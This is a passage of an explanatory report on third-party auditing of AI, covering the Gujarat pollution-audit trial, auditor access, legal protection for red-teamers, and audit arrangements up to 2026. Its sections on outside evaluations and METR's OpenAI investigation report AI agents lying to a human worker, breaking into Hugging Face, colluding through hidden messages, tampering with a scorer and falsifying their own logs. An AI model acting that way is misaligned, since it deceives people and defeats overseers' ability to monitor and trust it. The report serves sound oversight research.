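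The effects of accreditation would depend heavily on who ran the accreditation body. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) predicts that traditional audit firms, standards bodies and investors will strongly influence the field. If they also set the accreditation requirements, newsrooms and small charities may struggle to qualify. *Addressing the regulatory gap* describes audits by researchers and civil society as vital to the European system, which is a reason to keep the requirements modest.

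Finally, the paper proposed a register with at least a summary of every audit, open to the public or to people its managers had vetted. This would stop companies from hiding bad results, although publication can have side effects. After some American authorities began grading restaurants, grades gradually rose, and inspectors spent time on grading that could have gone to serious hazards. The accounting board compromises by keeping certain criticisms of an audit firm private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

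Raji and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was selective and that the measures might depend on one another. For example, access may be of little use if the auditor is not independent. Most of the studies they cited examined one feature at a time.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested several of these measures together in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required many polluting factories to hire an environmental auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The factories chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Given this gap, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

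Gujarat already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, could ban auditors who filed false reports, and did not let a firm audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, factories, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial that began in 2009 and covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

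- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

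Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked plants under the old rules. An auditor who wants to make a plant look clean without attracting attention might report a figure just below the legal limit. The table shows how many readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Plants | Auditors' readings | Engineers' checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
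| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

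Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution changed little. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network behind the study, reports a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which makes the result sound broader than it was. The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

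The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. These plants were most at risk of severe penalties if their pollution was reported honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%.

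Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four parts. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They thought the parts depended on one another. Without the checks, for instance, an auditor could just keep the higher fee. They tentatively estimated the scheme's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but warned that these figures relied on strong assumptions.

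Gujarat adopted much of the package in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random. They receive a predetermined fee, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. The new guidelines also require checks on auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

### Would the same rules work for AI?

An AI developer that hires its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest as a factory that does so. The trial is unusually good evidence that auditors respond to this conflict, and that certifying auditors and limiting repeat business may not be enough to stop them. Duflo and colleagues thought their findings were relevant to other kinds of audit, but cautioned that the details of any reform would depend on the industry.

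The repeat checks would be harder to copy. In Gujarat, engineers could remeasure a pollutant at the same outlet, usually within a couple of weeks, and compare the result with a legal limit. A second auditor could similarly check a hiring tool by recalculating its selection rates from the same records. But there is no agreed measurement or limit for judging whether an advanced model is safe, so two honest auditors could reach different conclusions. A bonus for matching the second auditor might then reward the first for guessing the second's conclusion.

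Random checks also catch dishonest auditors more reliably when each auditor does a lot of work. If an auditor falsified the results of ten visits and each visit had a 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance that at least one would be rechecked is about 89%. For an auditor who examined only two frontier models a year, it would be 36%. A regulator could instead recheck every audit of a frontier model, at much greater expense.

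Gujarat also had many audit firms, with 42 active in the first year, and each visit took about a day. Far fewer organisations can examine a frontier model, and they may need weeks to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggested assigning auditors for more than a year when they have to learn a client's business, but long assignments bring back some of the familiarity that made supplier inspectors lenient.

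Paying auditors from a central pool looks easier to adopt for AI, since it doesn't require agreement on how to measure safety. Someone would still need the authority to collect the money and choose the auditors. The cleaner water in Gujarat also depended on a regulator that punished the worst polluters, so better audits alone might produce accurate reports about AI systems without getting anyone to fix them. The full set of Gujarat reforms therefore suits products such as hiring software, which are numerous and have agreed tests, better than it suits frontier models.

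### What an auditor needs to see

Independent auditors still need enough information to reach a conclusion. In the 2022 survey, half of the auditors with no contract and 58% of those under contract lacked access to data or technical details they needed. None of the internal auditors lacked this access. Different levels of access let auditors do different things.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
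|---|---|---|
| Queries, or "black-box" access | The system's outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Compare error rates or look for dangerous answers |
| Log-probabilities | How likely the model considered each possible next word | See answers that the model came close to giving |
| Weights, or "white-box" access | The model's parameters and internal activity | Design stronger attacks, study the model's workings, or train it further to bring out hidden abilities |
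| Internal records | Training data, code, test results and interviews with staff | Find the causes of a fault and check claims about the developer's conduct |

Log-probabilities can strengthen the planted-number test for whether a developer trains on customers' documents. If the model doesn't reproduce the nine-digit number, queries alone can't show whether it was trained on the document. With log-probabilities, the auditor might see that the model assigned the number a probability of one in 1,000. That is a million times the probability of guessing it at random, and strong evidence that the document was in the training data.

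*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, which lets auditors query the system. Queries test the system itself instead of a description of it, work on any design, and carry less risk than handing over the model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more. The two positions are compatible, because black-box access can be necessary for every audit but sufficient only for some. *Gender Shades* needed only queries, but in Anthropic's experiment with a hidden objective, the only team that failed was the one limited to queries.

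Auditors disagree about how much a system's code matters. In the 2022 survey, 74% of all respondents rejected the idea that a bias audit can ignore a system's code and methods, but only 38% of third-party auditors did. The survey included only a handful of third-party auditors, many of whom had probably learned to work without the code.

### Legal protection for outside testers

Outsiders who test a product without permission can face legal threats. Raji and colleagues report that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying its advertising, and that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch. The facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had investigated it. A journalist who audits algorithms told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the law was the biggest barrier to the work. An American court had ruled that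 research into algorithmic discrimination did not break the federal anti-hacking law, but the journalist said courts remained divided.

Researchers who test chatbots also risk having their accounts closed. To find out whether a model will help with a crime, they have to ask it to, which looks to the company much like a real attempt at the crime. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two voluntary commitments to people who test their systems in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Companies would promise not to sue these people (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts for the testing (a technical safe harbour).

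Companies already had programmes that gave selected researchers early access or free computing credits. Longpre and colleagues welcomed these but wanted protection that depended less on a company's choice of researchers. Someone still has to distinguish good-faith testers from criminals posing as testers, and a company that does this alone can exclude its critics. A company's voluntary promise of protection also doesn't bind prosecutors. In 2023, the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, had asked governments to clarify and extend legal protections. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues also proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a way to send each report to every developer whose systems might have the same flaw.

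### Can an audit make a harmful system look respectable?

Some critics think that even a careful audit can do harm. In *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap*, Sloane (2021) warned that "algorithmic audit" had no clear definition, and that audits could become "toothless reputation polishers" or, worse, legitimise pseudoscientific products that should not exist. In *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury similarly argued that auditors of hiring tools often test for bias without questioning the assumptions behind the product. A tool that chose candidates at random could pass such an audit, and the company selling it could advertise the result.

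A company can also gain credibility from a test that no outsider carried out for it. Clearview AI claimed to be 100% accurate for all demographic groups according to a method used by the American Civil Liberties Union. This claim did not address whether Clearview had a right to the photographs it had collected, which was the subject of several legal actions. *Fairness Audits as Theater* lists other advantages of hiring a reputable auditor, including evidence of diligence in court, reassurance for employees and less pressure to change.

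In a partial reply, Geiger et al. (2024) report that none of the audits they studied resolved the issue that had worried people, but that the audits made room for wider arguments about how institutions should use algorithms. This defence works better for public audits than for confidential ones, which outsiders cannot discuss. The German Marshall Fund, a think tank, responded to "audit-washing" by asking for better audits. Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by ‘audit-washing’ practices* reports the fund's view that audits will not make AI more trustworthy "unless they are trustworthy themselves", and that people need to know who the auditor is.

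The objection that audits lend products undeserved credit is most convincing when the company sets the questions. An auditor is much less likely to do this if they may ask whether the product works, conclude that nobody should use it, and publish that conclusion. Refusing to audit would not remove bad products from the market, since companies can sell them without an audit.

By 2026, policymakers and companies were proposing many forms of outside assessment, including certification of models by private organisations, government approval before release, and assessors working inside AI companies. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a review published that September by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies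 more than the public. It gives the example of New York City's law on hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

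## Which companies and laws adopted third-party audits by 2026

By late 2026, several of the largest AI companies had shown outside researchers unreleased models, private logs and confidential reports, and Illinois had passed a law requiring annual audits. These arrangements differ widely, but five tests make them easier to compare.

| Test | Weak arrangement | Strong arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it? | A firm that the developer chooses and pays | A qualified auditor whom someone else assigns |
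| Is it compulsory? | The developer can refuse or stop | The law requires it, and an agency enforces the law |
| What access do auditors get? | The product that customers use | Unreleased models, internal records and staff |
| What do they publish? | A summary that the developer approves | Findings, methods and limits in the auditor's own words |
| What follows a bad finding? | Whatever the developer decides | A deadline for repairs, with penalties |

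An audit system can do well on one test and badly on another. Before its reforms, for example, Gujarat required polluting factories to be audited but let each factory choose and pay its auditor, and nobody trusted the reports.

### The first outside evaluations

In 2022 OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to ARC Evals, a team at a small non-profit called the Alignment Research Center. The team tested whether the model could escape its developer's control, for example by copying itself to other computers and acquiring money to pay for them, and concluded that the versions it tested could not. In one exercise, a researcher helped the model hire a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied falsely that it had a vision impairment.

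OpenAI described this work in its GPT-4 system card in March 2023. ARC Evals could not train the model further, which might have revealed hidden abilities, and it did not test the final version. It had also evaluated Anthropic's Claude. Later that year the team became a separate organisation, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which now does much of the best-documented outside work on frontier models.

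Governments began testing models soon afterwards. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and an American counterpart followed. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the US Commerce Department announced new agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Government testers don't depend on developers for income, but companies entered these agreements voluntarily. Testing a model covers less than an audit, since it doesn't reveal whether the company follows its own security rules or what it runs internally.

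### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI let METR investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents meant to work in isolation found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

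Some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents given those tasks looked for a way to fool the program that scored their work. The Decoder, citing OpenAI's announcement, had reported that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The difference matters for any fix, because protecting the solutions would do little to stop agents from tampering with the scoring.

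The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and some managed to make a transcript show one command when they had run another. METR found this kind of spoofing, all of it small-scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Chained hashes in an audit trail can't expose an entry that was false from the start, so an auditor would need a second record that the agents couldn't reach, such as one kept by the machine that carried out the commands.

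The investigators were two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, on contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, but invited them back after they raised questions about the data, and again after they reported that their set of transcripts was incomplete. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. These were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. It also warned that its data omitted a small part of the activity.

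METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used OpenAI's models for free and estimated that this use was worth about $400,000. Because METR had also agreed to terms with OpenAI, Costanza-Chock and colleagues might not count its work as a third-party audit.

Those terms let OpenAI choose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. METR could therefore tell the public much of what had happened at Hugging Face, but not whether OpenAI's fixes were adequate.

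OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public version, citing the need to protect its intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. At the top of the report, METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. This statement is useful because readers can't judge the importance of missing passages themselves, but they have to trust METR's judgement.

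METR also acknowledged that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. Even an unpaid auditor can feel this pressure if the company decides whether to allow future investigations. The US National Transportation Safety Board has less reason to worry about this when it investigates a plane crash, because it doesn't need the airline's invitation.

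The investigation does very well on access, reasonably well on publication, and badly on compulsion. METR had no power to make OpenAI act on its findings.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has used outside review more regularly. In October 2025 it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work or otherwise act against human wishes. The report described the exercise as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's own safety policy. Anthropic published it along with an internal and an external review. The external one, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts.

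In this format, the developer makes a claim and presents its evidence, and an outside reviewer with access to confidential material judges whether the evidence is good enough. This is similar to the assurance case that Brundage and colleagues recommended in 2020. The reviewer doesn't need to build its own case, but it may check only the risks that the developer thought to write about.

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had given METR a revised version on 3 March, about three weeks after the first, and METR expected the company to update the public text to match. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion. Anthropic had given METR non-public material for the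 review, so METR could tell the public how strong the case was without revealing the company's secrets, much as Brundage and colleagues had hoped auditors would. But other experts can't check how METR interpreted that material.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also covers a pilot assessment of four companies at once: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined the risk that AI agents the companies use internally might start operating outside their developers' control. Outsiders testing only public products could not study this risk. A joint assessment also makes it harder for one company to argue that outside scrutiny puts it at a disadvantage. As in the later OpenAI investigation, METR told readers whether the companies had removed anything important.

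Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, covered misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

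Anthropic deserves some credit for giving non-public material to a reviewer that then criticised its case in May, but it can choose a different reviewer next time.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

The best evidence on the fifth test is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Harvard research centre published in November 2026. Stephen Casper, who had argued in 2024 that auditors need more than black-box access, wrote it with three colleagues. They collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings:

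| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

Companies had publicly documented an adequate response to only 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%. The team found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

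A company counted as responding only if it described a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and credited the outside finding, so the 86% without a documented response is not the share of problems that companies ignored. Microsoft and IBM would probably have counted as responding to *Gender Shades*, because they mentioned it when they released better classifiers. Megvii would not, because it improved its product without any known mention of the study.

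Companies have ordinary reasons to make repairs quietly. A detailed announcement could help people get around a new safeguard, and lawyers may dislike admitting that the old one failed. Even if companies had silently dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 of the 179 would still have had no adequate response. Nobody outside the companies knows the real number. This is a problem for anyone deciding whether to rely on outside evaluations, because a repair that nobody can verify gives the public no more assurance than it had before.

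The Belfer researchers also compared evaluation organisations with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings, repairing faults and checking the repairs.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, the two-page text asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

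- Internal controls monitor the models' abilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and keep the models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

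Large listed companies have a similar structure for their accounts, with internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee. But accounting firms work to detailed standards, and a government-backed board inspects their work. Avani Desai (2026), whose company sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, correctly pointed out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to make the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. So two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its controls and ask it to look at only a few of them.

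The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

A bad finding goes to the board committee, which is better than leaving it with the managers who built the system, because directors can dismiss executives and delay products. But directors also owe duties to shareholders, who may lose money if a release is late. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Mascellino and Deutscher, 2026) does not mention any duty to show the auditor's report to the public.

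Deutscher noted that the companies had already adopted several of the practices in the accord. The most useful part may be the signatories' agreement to meet regularly and develop common standards, which could fill the gaps Desai described. According to the text, it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### From a task force to AVERI

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues wanted a coalition to create a task force on how to conduct and fund audits. No task force seems to have followed under that name, but several organisations took up its questions. The closest to the original idea is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Miles Brundage, the 2020 report's lead author, co-founded it in 2025 after leaving OpenAI, and it launched publicly in January 2026.

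In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes a think tank that wants to make third-party auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". AVERI develops standards and tools, and plans a few pilot audits with companies to learn what works, but it doesn't intend to become a regular auditor. One of its tools, BenchRisk, rates the quality of the tests developers use. An auditor could apply it to a company's confidential tests and report the rating without revealing the questions.

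AVERI launched with *Frontier AI Auditing*, the 2026 paper that defined an audit by its access to non-public information. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence readers can have in an audit's conclusions. Level 1 is a limited examination over a fixed period, similar to the outside evaluations that companies already allow. Higher levels require more access and more continuous checking. Level 4 should give enough confidence to support an international treaty, even if the company or country being audited is trying to deceive the auditors.

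Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They also wanted audits to cover whole organisations, including internal use of models, information security and how managers make decisions about safety.

A scale like this would make the accord less vague, since a company could no longer describe a two-week check and a year of close inspection in the same words. But customers could easily mistake the levels, which describe how thorough an audit was, for ratings of how safe the company is. Credit ratings had a simple scale too, and investors relied on the grade without asking how the agency had arrived at it.

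AVERI was also a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI systems. The forum's first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators' independence, their access and what they disclose. AVERI staff helped write it, but Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard". That might specify when a company must let auditors ask about its training process, and whether auditors should work on the company's laptops to protect its secrets.

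AVERI is only partly independent. Its listed funders include several foundations and investors, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though no current executives. The AI Underwriting Company insures AI products and has developed a standard for auditing them, so it would benefit if audits became routine. No donor provides most of the money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free use of their models. These ties are public, and a think tank can do less harm than an auditor that issues certificates, but AVERI will have its own conflicts of interest to manage while advising on the subject.

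### State laws

Legislators have often proposed compulsory audits of AI developers and then removed them. A 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to be audited annually from 2030, but the final law did not. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would also have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The final law dropped this requirement and relies mainly on developers to write and publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

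Illinois went further with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, which requires annual audits of frontier developers. Developers there therefore cannot stop inviting auditors if the reports are unfavorable. The law is the clearest legal adoption of the central proposal from 2020.

Annual audits suit companies whose business changes slowly. If a developer releases a new model every two months, a yearly audit will cover six models, which will have been in use for about six months on average. An annual audit therefore works better for checking the company's procedures, such as whether its staff tested every model before release, than for examining each model. To learn much about risks inside the company, auditors would also need to see the records of abandoned tests and internal models, as METR did.

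California also considered two bills about the auditors themselves. One of them, SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would get some protection if someone sued them over harm from their products. The design resembles a regulatory market, except that developers could choose not to take part. Virginia's HB 797 also concerns independent organisations that would verify AI systems.

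Legal protection gives companies a reason to seek certification, but it also makes lenient certifiers more harmful. A worthless certificate misleads customers even in a purely voluntary scheme, and under SB 813's approach it could also make it harder for an injured person to win compensation.

AB 1405, a more modest bill, would have required AI auditors to enrol in a public register, created a way to report their misconduct, and set rules on conflicts of interest. It would not have required any developer to undergo an audit. A register is still useful, because a state that later makes audits compulsory will need to know who can do them and which auditors have attracted complaints.

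The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft with no legal force, includes independent verification in the same part as transparency and whistleblower protection.

The European Union has come closer to a general requirement. Its 2025 code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models commits signatories to external evaluations, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act's underlying duties.

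### How New York City's audit law failed

New York City's law on hiring tools, Local Law 144, has achieved little. Since July 2023, it has required employers in the city to get an independent bias audit before using certain automated tools to choose candidates, renew the audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers, as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

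The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its score is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor or can overrule a person's judgement. An employer whose recruiters look at a score alongside other information can conclude that the law doesn't apply, and doesn't have to publish or explain that conclusion. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer uses no such tool, uses one the rules don't cover or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

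Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The tools may be that fair, but the same pattern could appear because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 20 of them get a ratio below 0.8. If all 80 employers with good results publish them, but only two of the other 20 do, about 2% of the 82 published audits will have a low ratio, compared with 20% of all the audits.

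Local Law 144 also sets no passing mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating the law, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The fine for a first violation is at most $500.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The city relied mainly on complaints, but applicants rarely know that software has scored them, so few could complain.

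Local Law 144 therefore makes audits compulsory in principle but not in practice. It does fairly well on publication by the employers that take part, and badly on consequences. Frontier developers would find it harder to avoid a similar law, because they are few and well known. California and New York also define frontier models by the compute used in training, which leaves less room for interpretation than asking how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. Even so, a state agency would have to check the developers' figures and read the audits.

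### Did the proposals cause the change?

AVERI has the best-documented link to the earlier proposals. Brundage traces its aims to the 2020 report, and Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote that report and proposed regulatory markets with Jack Clark, advises the organisation. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification of AI, helps fund it. AVERI also suggests an oversight board for AI auditors modelled on the one for accountants. Raji and colleagues proposed the same model in 2022, though Brundage does not discuss their paper in his launch essay.

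In other cases, the link to the earlier proposals is harder to establish. ARC Evals grew out of research on how to control advanced AI, and it first tested whether a model could escape that control, which was not the focus of the 2020 report. Anthropic published its first risk report with an outside review as practice for its own safety policy. The field is small, so the people involved may well have read the earlier proposals, but they could also have taken similar ideas from accounting or aviation. New York City passed its hiring law in 2021, before much of the literature on auditors was published.

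Incidents better explain some of the timing. OpenAI invited METR in after the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Decoder, METR then called on companies to log agents' misbehaviour and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the company's investigation. Mascellino also connected the accord's language on models that hack other systems with disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI about models that had gone beyond their test environments.

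Brundage roughly compared AI with other technologies and found that outside scrutiny usually rises sharply after an accident that kills many people or grows slowly over decades. He had several AI systems produce the scores for the comparison and warned readers not to take the details seriously. The pattern is still plausible and fits the history of financial auditing, where Enron's collapse led to a new oversight board.

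Customers and insurers also influence whether companies adopt audits. The AI Underwriting Company released its audit standard, AIUC-1, in 2025, with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives at large American firms, as Deutscher reported. It has since joined with the American accountants' professional body to offer AIUC-1 certification alongside SOC 2, a widely used examination of a company's security controls. The certification involves retesting AI agents every quarter. Businesses may insist that their suppliers be certified even if the law doesn't require it. But these buyers mostly want to know whether an agent will leak their data or make expensive mistakes, so their demand may do little to encourage audits of risks to other people. AVERI hopes insurers will charge companies less if they accept serious audits, which would give developers a financial reason to prefer a demanding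 auditor.
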